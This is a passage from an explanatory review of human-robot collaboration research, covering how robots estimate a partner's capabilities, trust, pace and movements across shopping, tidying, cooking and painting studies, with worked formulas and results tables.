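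Over the five rounds, the new robot's estimates of the participants' capabilities became more accurate. Its estimates of what they believed about its capabilities also moved closer to what it could actually do, but that would tend to happen whatever they believed, because the robot assumes that they learn from every outcome. The participants' own answers are better evidence of what they learned about the robot. After each round, they said whether the robot was better or worse than they were at picking up each item, and their answers gradually came to match reality.

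It is unclear which part of the method raised the rewards. The robot may have learned to collect the cleaning agent, or the participants may have learned to collect the sweets. The standard robot lacked both the model of the person's capabilities and the reward for correcting her beliefs, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. A third group, whose robot learned about the person but was not rewarded for correcting her beliefs, would have helped to separate them.

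### Whether people count failures

Lee and colleagues' robot assumes that a person learns about it by giving every success and failure equal weight. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested a more flexible version of this rule on 39 people who each completed 100 trials with simulated drones. It is the same kind of running total as in the University of Michigan's adviser, with separate step sizes for successes and failures. For most people, failures had the larger step size. In the long run, trust then settles at

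$$\frac{r\,w_s}{r\,w_s + (1-r)\,w_f}$$

where r is the robot's true success rate and w_s and w_f are the step sizes for successes and failures. The Fetch robot succeeds with 80% of yellow cups. If people judge ability in the same way as trust and give failures double weight, they will come to believe that its success rate is 67%. The robot, however, will think that they have learned the correct figure and see no need to teach them. Some people did not fit the rule at all. Four of the 39 reported very low trust almost throughout, and the trust of others swung up and down.

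People also distinguish between kinds of failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm meant to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before and after the video, participants bet money on either the robot or a coin toss. Each bet was combined with the person's stated confidence to give a score from −5 to 5. On average, the score fell by 3.4 points when the robot pushed the bottle without gripping it and by 2.5 when it froze. It fell by only 0.7 when the robot threw away a stapler instead, and did not fall when it threw away a reusable flask. The overall difference between failures just missed significance after correction for multiple tests. People rated a robot that failed and then succeeded in the same video about the same as one that succeeded straight away, even though a simple count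 would have included the failure.

The frozen robot moved towards the bottle, stopped, and eventually withdrew. A robot hovering over sweets may look much the same, so people could mistake its signal for a breakdown. In another video, the robot put a marker pen in a mug, and some viewers thought it was disobeying its instructions rather than unable to follow them. So people can confuse a robot's inability with unwillingness, just as a robot can confuse a person's.

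A failure can also affect what people think of the robot's other abilities. In *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026) had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them, either in the same way each time or in three different ways. Varied failures lowered people's trust in the robot and their opinion of its intelligence more than repeated ones did. Lee and colleagues' model can't represent this effect because it keeps separate counts for each item. However, the study supports the general idea of having a robot signal what it cannot do, since people rated the robot higher when it acknowledged its failures, even if it only said that something might have gone wrong.

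### What the shopping task leaves out

When the robot plans, it simulates a person who follows a fixed policy. Lee and colleagues chose this to avoid an endless loop in which each partner plans around the other's plans. But real people may adapt as the robot learns. For example, a participant may stop signalling that she needs cleaning agent once the robot starts collecting it. A robot that expects her to keep signalling might then conclude that she has all the bottles she needs.

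The model also assumes that both partners know their own abilities and can see whether each attempt succeeded. In the study, the researchers told participants what they could pick up. At home, Marta may not know whether she can lift the big pot until she tries.

The robot also has to know the physics of its world in advance. This is easy when an item is either in the bag or not. But if a pot slips from Marta's hands in the kitchen, she may be too weak to hold it or the handle may be greasy. The robot should count the slip as evidence about her ability only in the first case, but it can't tell the cases apart unless it knows how grease affects a grip.

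Finally, every round used the same four items. The robot could learn that a participant never picks up cleaning agent, but its counts gave it no information about whether she could pick up a bottle of bleach or a hot pan. Gao and colleagues make this objection to success counts in general, and prefer to model a basic ability, such as reach, that many tasks depend on. The shopping study shows that a team can benefit over several rounds from learning who can do what, but it did not test abilities that carry over from one task to another. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) tries to infer such abilities.

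## Tidying and cooking: one model of a partner's abilities for many tasks

The shopping robot counted successes separately for each item, so what it learned about bottles didn't help it with pans. Tisnikar and colleagues' robot uses a single list of yes-or-no capabilities for its partner, such as "can pick things up in the study". It infers the list from jobs the pair have finished and uses it to plan jobs they have never done together. If Marta can't pick things up in the study, she can't collect dirty plates or fetch a blanket from there.

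### A new partner and a new job

The work belongs to a field called ad hoc teamwork. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) defines this as the problem of building agents that can cooperate with new teammates without prior coordination. Its running example is a football match between strangers. The players have not trained together or agreed on positions, and none of them can change how the others play, but they all want their side to win.

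A common solution is to give the robot a set of types, each a complete rule for how one kind of teammate acts. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which type its new partner is. This can be quick if the set includes someone like that partner. But a type describes behaviour in only one task, so knowing that someone plays football like a striker does not help predict how they will wash dishes.

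*Online Human Capability Estimation through Reinforcement Learning and Interaction* (Sun, Cohn and Leonetti, 2023) describes an earlier method that already used capabilities instead. The designer specifies what each of the robot's actions requires of the person. For instance, driving fast on a guided tour requires a visitor who can walk fast. The robot adjusts its behaviour to the visitor by trial and error, and treats the resulting behaviour as evidence about what the visitor can do. Once it is sure enough that someone can't walk fast, it no longer drives fast anywhere, even in corridors where it has not yet left them behind.

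Sun and colleagues also tried this on a real robot that searched six rooms for objects with a partner. The robot estimated whether the partner could walk fast, tell red from orange, see distant objects and locate sounds. They tested three combinations of these abilities in runs of several hundred actions, and the estimates eventually became correct for all three. But the method needed practice in simulation with different combinations of abilities, and the robot had to learn from scratch for each task.

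### From a finished job to a list of capabilities

Tisnikar, Leonetti and colleagues replace this practice with a planner, a program that can work out the steps towards any goal in a given setting. They call their method CE-CM, for capability estimation via contextual models. The planner uses the capability list to determine what is possible. If an action needs a capability the partner lacks, attempting it changes nothing. The same action can need different capabilities in different places, so Marta may be able to pick up a plate in the kitchen but not in the study.

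After each job, the robot does the following:

1. It draws 500 capability lists at random. In the household experiments, each capability has an 80% chance of being on a list.
2. For each list, it plans the job the pair have just finished, for both partners, as if the list were true.
3. It compares each plan with what happened and keeps the lists whose plans are similar enough.
4. For each capability, it works out the share of kept lists that include it. Lists kept after earlier jobs count too.
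5. It assumes that the partner has every capability whose share is above one half.
6. It plans the next job for both partners on this assumption, but carries out only its own part.

To measure similarity in the household, the robot describes each situation as a set of facts, such as "the plate is in the kitchen". The distance between the plan and the record is the fraction of all their facts that appear in only one of them. If they share 8 out of 10 facts, the distance is 0.2, which is below the limit of 0.24, so the robot keeps the list. If they share only 7, the distance is 0.3 and the robot discards the list.

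Suppose the job is to take a clean plate to the bedroom. The robot knows that Marta would rather carry plates herself, yet she leaves this one to the robot. Most lists that include "can place objects in the bedroom" lead to a plan in which she carries it, so the robot discards them. If it keeps ten lists and only two include this capability, its estimate is

$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{bedroom}} = \frac{\text{kept lists that include it}}{\text{all kept lists}} = \frac{2}{10} = 0.2$$

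This is below one half, so the robot stops assigning Marta the job of putting things down in the bedroom.

Statisticians call this approach approximate Bayesian computation. Applying Bayes' rule exactly would require calculating the probability of what happened under every possible list, and 20 capabilities allow more than a million lists. Sampling avoids that calculation, but the way the robot combines its samples has two weaknesses.

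The first is that it averages each capability separately. Suppose Marta leaves a plate in the study for the robot to fetch. Either she can't enter the study, or she can't pick things up there, or both. If the robot keeps exactly the lists with at least one of these limits, "can enter the study" and "can pick things up in the study" will each appear in 44% of them. Both figures are below half, so the robot concludes that she can do neither, although either limit alone would explain what it saw. When the next job is to leave a blanket in the study, the robot may take over work she could have done.

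The second is that the robot pools the lists from different jobs, and the published algorithm draws new lists from the same starting assumption each time. After the plate, Marta and the robot might do a job only in the kitchen. This job provides no evidence about the bedroom, so about 80% of the lists kept after it will include "can place objects in the bedroom". If the robot keeps 40 lists, the estimate becomes (2 + 32)/50, or 0.68, and the robot starts assigning her that action again. Under Bayes' rule, the estimate would have stayed at 0.2.

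### Tidying a simulated flat

These weaknesses did little harm in the first experiment, a simulated household called TidyUP. A robot and a simulated person clean a plate, a bowl, a toothbrush and a blanket and put them in the right rooms. The 20 capabilities are four actions (entering, picking up, putting down and washing) in each of five rooms. The robot can do everything. It also knows the cost of each action for each partner. For example, handling the plate or the bowl has a cost of 1 for the person and 4 for the robot.

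Tisnikar and colleagues created two partners. The less able one could go anywhere but could handle objects only in the kitchen and bathroom. The more able one could do everything except put objects down in the bedroom and living room. There were 20 runs of five jobs each.

Each draw had less than a one in 300,000 chance of matching the less able partner's exact list, but the robot did not need an exact match. A list that is wrong only about capabilities that didn't matter in a job leads to the same plan as the right list, so the robot keeps it. Different capabilities matter in different jobs, so over several jobs the averages can approach the right list even if no single sample matches it. After five jobs, the estimates were almost entirely correct for both partners.

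The simulated person corrected the robot whenever its next action conflicted with the person's own plan. At first, the person corrected about 75% of the robot's actions. After five jobs, this fell to under 30% with the more able partner and under 5% with the less able one. Some of the remaining corrections occurred because the two plans gave the same work to the same partner but in a different order. The plans' division of work overlapped by more than 75% with the more able partner and more than 95% with the less able one. The less able partner was probably easier to predict because her limits left fewer ways to divide the work.

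The researchers compared this with two simpler robots. One always assumed that its partner could do everything. The other assumed she could do only what it had seen her do, and its estimates improved more slowly. In a household where each action reveals a specific capability, this second robot is unlikely to overestimate its partner, but it treats anything she has not yet had reason to do as impossible for her.

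### What a partner can do and what she will do

In the household, action costs usually made one division of the work clearly best. Tisnikar and colleagues also tested CE-CM in a version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks fetch, chop, plate and deliver food. Combining three kitchens with three recipes gave nine jobs. The robot learned from five and planned the other four without further learning. The list of partner capabilities had ten entries. Of the three types of partner, one could not handle vegetables, one could not cut or deliver, and one could not handle plates or deliver.

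After five jobs, the robot was wrong about roughly two of the ten capabilities. It assigned its partner far fewer impossible actions than before, and its plans for the four new jobs consisted mostly of feasible actions. For all three types, it did better than a robot that assumed a fully able partner. But the share of actions the partner corrected barely changed for the first two types and fell only modestly for the third.

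A capability list rules out some plans but doesn't choose among the rest. Suppose Marta and the robot can both chop and both carry plates. Making the salad takes the same time whether she chops and the robot carries the plates, or the other way round. Even with a perfect list, a robot that picks one of these two plans at random will match hers only half the time, and with four equally good plans, only a quarter of the time. The choice between equally good plans depends on a preference or a convention, meaning a way of dividing the work that the pair have developed.

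People can change how they divide work with a partner even when the partner's abilities stay the same. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) demonstrated new software for such experiments with 23 people, who each played 20 rounds of Overcooked with the same AI partner, whose way of playing was fixed. Over time, people delivered more of the dishes themselves, but the pairs' scores did not measurably change. The people may have become more skilled, but the AI could do most of the task alone, so its abilities did not require them to take over the deliveries. A list of the AI's abilities would not have shown this shift, because those abilities were the same in every round.

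*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) finds that Overcooked agents trained by playing with copies of themselves also settle into different conventions. An agent trained with a varied population of these agents coordinated better with unfamiliar partners, including people, than agents trained by earlier methods. This training produces a robot that can cope with many partners, but it does not give the robot a description of Marta that it could use when they put away the groceries.

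A list of a partner's abilities can be useful even when it fails to predict what the partner will do. If the robot expects Marta to chop when she would rather carry plates, she has to correct it. But if it leaves the plates to her when she can't carry them, the salad won't reach the table unless someone notices. CE-CM mainly prevented this second kind of mistake. Tisnikar and colleagues suggest that a future method should estimate capabilities and preferences together, as the shopping robot estimated capabilities and goals together.

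### Fifteen people in the kitchen

Capabilities are also harder to infer when there are several good plans. CE-CM compares what happened against a single plan for each list. If that plan has Marta chop but she decides to plate, the robot may discard the correct list.

Tisnikar and colleagues therefore developed an extension, CE-CM-Div, that generates up to 50 different plans for each list. It keeps the list c if at least one of them is close enough to the record:

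$$\min_{\tau \in \Delta_c} L(\tau, \tau_{\text{obs}}) \le \varepsilon$$

Here Δ_c is the set of plans for that list, τ_obs is what happened, L is the distance and ε is the limit. The plans must differ by a minimum amount, and a moderate minimum worked best. If the minimum is too low, the set may contain many near-copies of one plan, and if it is too high, the robot discards useful plans.

To test this on human behaviour, the researchers had 15 people each play 15 rounds of Overcooked, five with each of the three sets of limits, and recorded all 225 games. The screen showed participants which actions they were not allowed to take and what their partner, a program called Robbie, was about to do. Participants could overrule Robbie, which had trained with fully able partners and did not adapt. In some combinations of kitchen and recipe, everyone played almost the same way, while in others people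 with identical limits used quite different strategies.

The researchers then ran both methods on the recordings. CE-CM typically kept fewer than 10 of its 500 lists per game, and often could not update its estimate. CE-CM-Div had kept between 120 and 175 lists after five games. The table gives the share of the ten capabilities that each method got wrong. The last column gives the error of a robot that assumes the person can do everything, calculated from the number of capabilities missing from each list.

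| What the person could not do | CE-CM (one plan per list) | CE-CM-Div (up to 50 plans) | Assuming full ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.3 |
| Cut or deliver | 0.75 | 0.39 | 0.2 or 0.4 |
| Handle plates or deliver | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.3 |

The second row has two possible values because "cannot cut" may mean that the person lacks only the capability to chop, or that they also lack the two capabilities for using knives.

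Considering many plans clearly helped. When the robot considered only one, it did about as well as tossing a coin for each capability in two cases, and much worse in the third. But CE-CM-Div was barely more accurate than a robot that had learned nothing and assumed its partner had every capability. Tisnikar and colleagues made that comparison for the simulated partners but not for the human data. The error rate is a crude measure, since it counts a missed limit and an imagined limit equally. A robot that finds two real limits and wrongly adds one could be more useful than one that finds none, and it is impossible to tell from the error rates alone which kind of mistake CE-CM-Div made.

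One possible reason for the high error is that CE-CM-Div ignores how many of a list's plans fit the partner's behavior. Suppose Marta leaves the plates alone, which she would do in 10 of 50 good plans if she were fully able and in all 50 if she couldn't handle plates. If she is equally likely to follow any of the plans, this behavior is five times as probable if she can't handle plates, and Bayes' rule would raise the probability of that limit from 0.5 to 0.83. CE-CM-Div keeps both lists because each has at least one plan that fits, so it learns nothing from the observation. Allowing for different strategies makes it less likely to reject the right list but also makes wrong lists harder to rule out.

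Ye and colleagues avoid this by scoring each list according to how probable it makes every action the two partners took. They used CE-CM-Div as a comparison in their carrying simulations. A helper robot first watched a robot with a hidden fault work with another robot, then took the other robot's place on a new job with obstacles in the way. After eight demonstrations, the pair succeeded in the three settings as follows:

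| What the helper knew about its partner | Rod in two dimensions | Arms on fixed bases | Arms on mobile bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 52% | 0% | 26% |
| Estimate from CE-CM-Div | 56% | 44% | 37% |
| Estimate from Ye and colleagues' method | 93% | 85% | 63% |
| True limits | 96% | 89% | 70% |

Even the rough estimates from CE-CM-Div were better than none, especially for arms on fixed bases. A helper that only imitated the demonstrations failed every time on the new jobs, which supports the idea of carrying over a partner's capabilities rather than her past behaviour. In the fixed-base setting, though, CE-CM-Div was no more accurate after eight demonstrations than after one. The comparison also favours Ye and colleagues' method, because it interprets the robots' behaviour using the same rule that generated it, and people would not follow that rule as closely.

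### Who corrects the robot

CE-CM assumes that the partner knows what both she and the robot can do, and that she overrules the robot whenever its action does not fit her plan. The robot can then treat the finished job as an example of how the pair should work, given her limits. In the human study, participants could see Robbie's next action and press a key to change it. For this to work at home, Marta would have to watch the robot all day.

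If Marta doesn't correct the robot, it could go on believing indefinitely that she can't do something she can. Suppose it wrongly concludes that she can't carry boxes to the cellar. It carries them itself, she lets it, and the record of the finished job fits its belief. The robot also learns only from the situations that result and doesn't treat a correction as separate evidence. Yet Marta taking a box back would be an unusually clear sign that she can carry it, or at least thinks she can.

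Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) address this risk in *Knowing When Not to Help*, because people who get too much help in rehabilitation may stop using the abilities they have. Their robot estimates which arm positions a person can reach. It asks the person to try the positions where its estimate is least certain, updates the estimate after each success or failure, and then places objects at the edge of the estimated reach so that the person still has to make an effort. Ten students made sandwiches with a real robot arm while wearing resistance bands that restricted their movement. They found this robot more physically engaging than one that always moved the ingredients close to them, and they still picked up all four ingredients. The robot needed 20 test reaches beforehand, which is a lot for making a sandwich, but it did not depend on anyone correcting it.

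CE-CM also takes the goal and both partners' preferences as given. This can lead the robot to mistake a preference for an inability, the reverse of the usual error. If Marta hates carrying plates but the robot assumes she likes it, it may attribute the plates she leaves behind to an inability. It would then apply the same error to other tasks, where a mistake about her preferences might have done less harm.

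As in the shopping study, the experimenters set the participants' limits and told them what those limits were. Real limits are often a matter of degree. CE-CM's lists cannot express that Marta can carry a box if it is light, unless the designer adds a separate entry for light boxes. The designer has to write the entries for each setting in advance, so a list about vegetables and knives cannot be used in the simulated flat. The method has transferred a model of a partner's capabilities from one kitchen and recipe to another, but not from cooking to tidying.

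Adding more partners would also be difficult. With two cooks who each have 11 possible actions, the planner has to check 120 combinations at every step, excluding the one where both do nothing. With three cooks, there would be 1,330. CE-CM-Div needs even more computation because it searches for many plans for every list. Tisnikar and colleagues expect that larger teams would need a planner that splits the job into parts or assigns roles.

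### When abilities change

Tisnikar and colleagues tested a change of abilities once, in simulation. The partner in Overcooked could not cut or deliver at first. After five jobs, it could cut but could no longer handle plates, and it still could not deliver. The robot had to discover both changes. Its error eventually fell to about 0.1, or one capability in ten.

The history before this change was short. A long one should make the robot slower to adapt, as it did for the robot that had become sure Marta was careful, because old lists count as much as new ones. Suppose the robot has kept 30 lists after each of 20 jobs, and none of them include "can carry boxes to the cellar" because Marta has a bad knee. Her knee heals, and every list kept from then on includes this ability. If the robot still keeps 30 lists per job, it would need 21 more jobs before more than half of its lists included the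 ability. Discarding old lists would speed this up, but the robot would also forget limits that had not come up for a while.

In a second task, Liu and colleagues tightened real participants' resistance bands partway through to imitate fatigue. When a participant could no longer grasp a cube on a shelf, the robot asked for more test reaches and moved the cube to the nearest place it now estimated they could reach. The robot could therefore respond to a change during a task, but Liu and colleagues did not report how accurate its new estimates were. Fatigue also wears off. If Marta can carry boxes in the morning but not in the evening, a list with a single yes or no for boxes will be wrong for part of every day.

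## Repeated painting work: learning a person's pace and movements

A capability list records whether Marta can carry a box, but not how long she takes or where she walks while carrying it. A robot working within arm's reach of her needs to know both, because it has to wait if she takes longer than it expects, and it gets in her way if it doesn't know where her hands will be. Cuellar, Hagenow and Shah (2026) built a planner called RAPIDDS that learns a person's pace and movements over repeated rounds of the same job. Before each round, it uses what it has learned to change the schedule and the robot's motions.

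### What the planner minimises

RAPIDDS looks for the plan with the lowest total cost:

$$z = T + \gamma \sum_{j} \max_{i \in C_j} S_i(\xi_j) + \lambda D$$

T is the expected time for the whole round. ξ_j is the robot's motion during its task j, and C_j is the set of the person's tasks that overlap with it in time. S_i measures how close that motion comes to the path the person usually takes during task i, from almost 0 when they are far apart to 1 when they touch. D penalizes giving the same task to the same partner repeatedly, which encourages varied assignments. The planner needs this variety early on because it can only learn how long Marta takes on a task if she sometimes does it. In the simulations, λ stays constant for the first half of the rounds and then drops to zero. The idea comes from *Coordinating Human-Robot Teams with Dynamic and Stochastic Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan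 and Gombolay, 2020).

The weight γ sets how much delay the planner will add to keep the robot away from the person. With times in seconds and γ = 12, a motion that cuts straight across the person's path is penalized as much as a 12-second delay. The designer chooses γ and it stays fixed, so RAPIDDS learns how people behave but not what they care about. Some people in the study seemed more comfortable than others with the robot close by, and Cuellar and colleagues suggest learning γ in future work.

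### Updating pace and path

For each of the person's tasks, the robot assumes that durations follow a normal distribution whose mean and spread it doesn't know. It starts from a prior estimate, for instance one based on other people, which counts as a certain number of observations. Suppose that estimate is 20 seconds and counts as two observations. If Marta then takes 30 and 32 seconds, the new mean is

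$$\frac{2 \times 20 + 30 + 32}{2 + 2} = 25.5 \text{ seconds}$$

The two observations also change the robot's estimate of how much Marta's times vary. If the estimated standard deviation started at about 3 seconds, they could raise it to about 5, even though her times differ by only 2 seconds. This is because the model attributes part of the gap between her times and the starting estimate to inconsistency on her part. The planner then allows for more variation than she shows, and the estimate corrects only slowly.

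For movements, the robot keeps a cost map of the workspace for each of the person's tasks. The cost of a point x is based on its distance from the nearest point on the person's path:

$$s_i(x) = \exp(-\kappa \times \text{distance})$$

Here κ sets how quickly the cost falls with distance. The starting map is an average over other people. After each round, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update the cost at a set of sampled points, then retrains a small neural network that fills in the values between them. This takes a few seconds. The cost of a whole motion is the highest value it passes through.

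Suppose κ is 2 per metre, left-handed people reach to within 10 cm of a tray on the left, and right-handed people stay 60 cm away from it. The cost at the tray is then 0.82 for left-handed people and 0.30 for right-handed people, and a starting map based equally on both groups has a cost of 0.56 there. If the starting map counts as one observation, one round with a left-handed person raises the cost to 0.69, and three rounds raise it to 0.75.

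The map compares whole paths without accounting for when each partner is at a given point. The robot therefore avoids places the person will have left by the time it arrives, which is safe but can waste time.

### Choosing the schedule and the motions together

The robot's motion depends on what the person is doing at the same time, which depends on the schedule. The schedule in turn depends on how long each motion takes. RAPIDDS uses a genetic search, which keeps a pool of schedules, makes variations of the good ones and discards the worst. For each schedule, it works out which tasks overlap, generates suitable robot motions and checks whether their durations change the overlaps. If they do, it generates new motions and checks again until the overlaps stop changing. It then simulates the round many times with durations drawn from its model of the person, and averages the total time.

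The motions come from a diffusion model, a neural network that starts with random noise and turns it into a motion in small steps. RAPIDDS steers the model with a method that Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) developed for generating images, molecules and DNA, described in *Derivative-Free Guidance in Continuous and Discrete Diffusion Models with Soft Value-Based Decoding*. At each step, the program draws several candidates (Li and colleagues recommend 5 to 20), estimates a score for the finished result of each, and continues with the best one. In RAPIDDS, motions score higher if they are quick and stay away from the person. What the robot learns about Marta changes only the scoring, so it never has to retrain the diffusion model for her.

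A planner can also learn to avoid interference without mapping anyone's movements. In *Learning and planning for optimal synergistic human-robot coordination in manufacturing contexts*, Sandrini, Faroni and Pedrocchi (2025) estimate from past runs how much each human task slows each robot task. Their robots have to slow down or stop when a person comes near, so interference shows up as lost time. If a robot task takes 10 seconds alone and 15 seconds beside a certain human task, the ratio is 1.5, and a planned overlap of 4 seconds adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 seconds. In simulations and in tests disassembling real electronic waste, schedules based on these ratios cut the total time by up to 18% and kept people and robots further apart. But the method changes only who does what and when, so if two tasks have to overlap, it cannot look for a different way of moving.

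### A left-handed painter

Cuellar and colleagues demonstrated RAPIDDS on a painting job with a real robot arm. The person prepares a vice and then secures a workpiece in it. Meanwhile, the robot moves paint from a left and a right tray into a mixing bowl. When both have finished, either can brush the paint on.

Someone who secures the piece with their left hand reaches into the space the robot needs for the left tray. The robot should therefore do that tray first, while the person is still preparing the vice. But it has to choose the order before it sees which hand they use in that round, so it has to remember earlier rounds.

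The researchers varied γ and whether the robot was free to choose the mixing order. With a left-handed person, the robot behaved as follows:

| Mixing order | γ | First round | After learning which hand the person uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 12 | Random order, so it may get in the way | Left tray first |
| Free | 25 | Slower motions that keep their distance | Left tray first, with efficient motions |
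| Free | 85 | Waits while the person secures the piece | Left tray first, with no waiting |
| Right tray must come first | 12 | May get in the way | Left tray second, with a slower motion that avoids the person |

When the tasks could be done in any order, learning removed the conflict between working fast and keeping a distance from the person. A cautious robot no longer had to wait, and a hasty one no longer got in the way. When the order was fixed, knowing how the person's hand moved only let the robot choose a slower path around it, so this is the case where changing the robot's motions as well as its schedule makes a difference.

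The robot does not need to know why Marta uses her left hand, because the best plan for this job is the same whether she prefers that hand or has hurt her right wrist. That makes the learning problem easier than the ones in the shopping and tidying studies. But the map describes only particular movements in a particular place. It would not help the robot predict which hand she will use to open a cupboard, and it would probably be wrong if someone moved the vice.

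For some people, learning both pace and movements works no better than learning just one. Cuellar and colleagues simulated a fetching game with four kinds of person, who were fast or slow and took a route through the middle or round the outside. Over 16 rounds, RAPIDDS, which learns both, found better plans than a movement-only version for three of the four kinds, and better plans than a duration-only version for two. For the others, the simpler version did just as well.

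### Thirty-two trained painters

The researchers then tested RAPIDDS with 32 people aged 18 to 35. Each did seven rounds of the painting job with each of four systems, in a balanced order. One system learned both durations and movements, one learned only movements, one learned only durations, and one learned nothing. For each system, the researchers measured how far the costs fell from the first round to the average of the last three.

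Learning movements significantly reduced the spatial cost (p < .001), and learning durations significantly reduced the time cost (p < .005). Of the four systems, participants ranked those that learned movements significantly higher (p < .005). With these systems, they were more likely to say that the team worked fluently and improved over time, and less likely to say that the robot got in their way. This suggests that the lower spatial cost corresponded to something participants noticed.

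Cuellar and colleagues report no such preference for learning durations. In this job, the person's pace mainly affects the decision about who does the brushing. People probably notice saving a few seconds there less than they notice a robot arm in front of their hand.

However, the researchers created the differences between participants by telling half to secure the piece with their left hand and half with their right, and by training half to brush quickly and half slowly. Participants practised until their performance was consistent, which usually took five to eight rounds. The study shows that the robot can pick up clear, stable habits within a few rounds. People's natural habits may be less regular. For example, someone might switch hands whenever a screw is awkward to reach.

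The even split between hands also favours learning, because a robot that assumed either hand would be wrong for about half the participants. Only about one person in ten is left-handed, so in an ordinary workshop a robot that assumed the right hand would usually be correct from the start. As with the University of Michigan's adviser, the benefit of learning depends on how well the default assumption fits the users.

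### The cost of trying people out

Suppose the robot takes 25 seconds to brush on the paint and expects a new person to take 30, an estimate again worth two observations. Marta actually takes 15. A robot that only minimised expected time would do the brushing itself in every round and never learn her pace. With the bonus for variety, it might let her brush in the first and third rounds. Its estimate for her would fall to 25 and then to 22.5 seconds, so she would do the brushing from then on. Over seven rounds, brushing would take 115 seconds instead of 175. But if she took 40 seconds, the same two trials would add 30 seconds and bring no benefit.

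The painting study gives little evidence about this drawback because it compares the first round with the last three and leaves out rounds 2 to 4. If the bonus ended halfway, as in the simulations, the omitted rounds include most of those in which the robot was trying out assignments it would not otherwise have chosen. The drawback was probably small anyway, because brushing was the only task that could be reassigned.

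Liu and colleagues tested exploration more directly. In their study, 90 people worked in pairs on LEGO models while a robot arm fetched the parts. Each pair built the same six parts of a model in each of five rounds, and the scheduler decided who built which. Its penalty for repetition was

$$D = \frac{1}{n_t n_a} \sum_i \sum_a \left| \bar{r}_i - r_{i,a} \right|$$

where r_{i,a} is the number of times person a has done task i, r̄_i is the average of that number across the team, and n_t and n_a are the numbers of tasks and team members. Suppose one person has built a part twice and the other has never built it. If the first person builds it again, the sum for this part is 3, and if the other person does, it is 1. With six tasks, two people and λ = 50, the difference is worth 50 × 2/12, or about 8 seconds. The scheduler will accept a round up to that much longer to see the other person try.

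Pairs with strong exploration improved their total time most from the first round to the later ones. Pairs with no exploration came second, and pairs whose exploration weight the scheduler gradually reduced came last, perhaps because the scheduler settled on a plan before it had tried enough alternatives. Liu and colleagues report p = 0.0036 for the overall difference, but their test statistic corresponds to p = 0.036. Strong exploration was significantly better than none only after the researchers narrowed the 45 pairs to 27 with similar first-round times.

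It is also unclear when exploration worked best. According to the longer account, the best scheduler explored in the first half of the session and then mostly minimised time, a pattern similar to the one RAPIDDS uses. But *Human-Robot Team Coordination with Dynamic and Latent Human Task Proficiencies* (Liu, Natarajan and Gombolay, 2020), a shorter account of the 90-person experiment, describes the best scheduler as exploring throughout. In that version, the scheduler that explored in the first half and then stopped performed worst. The experiment therefore gives RAPIDDS's choice less support than it first appears to.

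People rated their working relationship with the robot higher when it explored strongly than when it did not explore. Trust did not differ significantly overall, but the slower member of each pair trusted the robot more when it explored. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because exploration evened out the workload.

### People who get faster

RAPIDDS assumes that Marta's pace varies around a fixed average. This fits people who have already practised, like the participants in the painting study, but beginners speed up. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues had 18 people build six LEGO models five times each, and found that average times followed a learning curve:

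$$y = c + k e^{-\beta i}$$

Here y is the time for the i-th attempt, c is the time the person eventually settles at, k sets how much slower they are at first, and β is how quickly they learn. For one of the models, the fitted curve gives about 212 seconds for the first attempt, 152 for the second and 125 for the third, then levels off at 102. A robot that averaged these three times would expect the fourth attempt to take 163 seconds, while the curve predicts 112.

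The scheduler starts with the average person's curve and adjusts it after each attempt with a Kalman filter, a method that weighs a prediction against a noisy new measurement. In simulations, this reduced the error in predicting a new worker's times by 59% on average, compared with using the average curve throughout.

Better predictions also led to better schedules. For three simulated workers with 20 tasks, the average improvement over a fixed schedule was 4.5% per round. Liu and colleagues report an "aggregate" improvement of 44.8%, which is the sum of the gains from ten rounds. The average gain was 4.0% without the exploration bonus and only 0.1% without individual predictions, so most of the benefit came from learning each worker's curve. With 50 tasks, the gain was 1.9% per round with exploration and 1.5% without.

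If people improve with practice, giving them a task also changes how good they will be at it. Suppose Marta has never brushed on paint before, and would take 40, 27, 21, 18, 17, 16 and 15 seconds over seven attempts. If RAPIDDS lets her try twice, it estimates from those two times that she needs about 32 seconds, and gives the job back to the robot, which takes 25. But she would have finished all seven rounds in 154 seconds, compared with 175 for the robot.

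Altundas, Wang and colleagues (2023) address this choice between using the fastest worker now and giving practice to someone who may become faster in *Learning Coordination Policies over Heterogeneous Graphs for Human-Robot Teams*. They trained a neural network to schedule simulated teams over several rounds, with human learning curves based on the LEGO work. The network produced better schedules than the other methods they tried. The simulated workers always improved along these curves, so the result does not show how often a real scheduler could tell a slow beginner from someone who will stay slow.

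### People who get tired

Fatigue has the opposite effect, and rest can reverse it. *Understanding and Modeling Perceived Cognitive and Physical Strain Dynamics* (2026), a study of construction work with robots, found that reported mental strain rose roughly linearly over an hour of work, while recovery during rest followed a curve. People also differed in how they responded to physical work. Reported strain is not a measure of speed, but if strain slows people down, neither a fixed average nor a learning curve will predict their times well.

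Suppose Marta brushes in 20 seconds in the morning and 30 in the evening. RAPIDDS would estimate an average of about 25, which is wrong at both times. If the robot takes 22 seconds, RAPIDDS would always assign it the brushing, even though Marta is faster in the morning. *A Review of Personalisation in Human-Robot Collaboration and Future Perspectives* (2025) describes a scheduler that uses personalised fatigue models to keep both working time and workers' fatigue low. RAPIDDS has no such model. It also learns and plans only between rounds, so it would not detect that Marta had slowed down until the round was over.

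The LEGO study could not test for this either, because its sessions lasted only about 45 minutes. Liu and colleagues call for longer ones. Cuellar and colleagues propose that a robot should detect when a person's behaviour has changed and ask them about it. Asking would be especially useful if the robot caused the change. For example, Marta might start using her right hand just to stay clear of the robot's arm. Without asking, the robot would record her reaction to it as her own habit.

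## Carrying a table: when the person adapts to the robot

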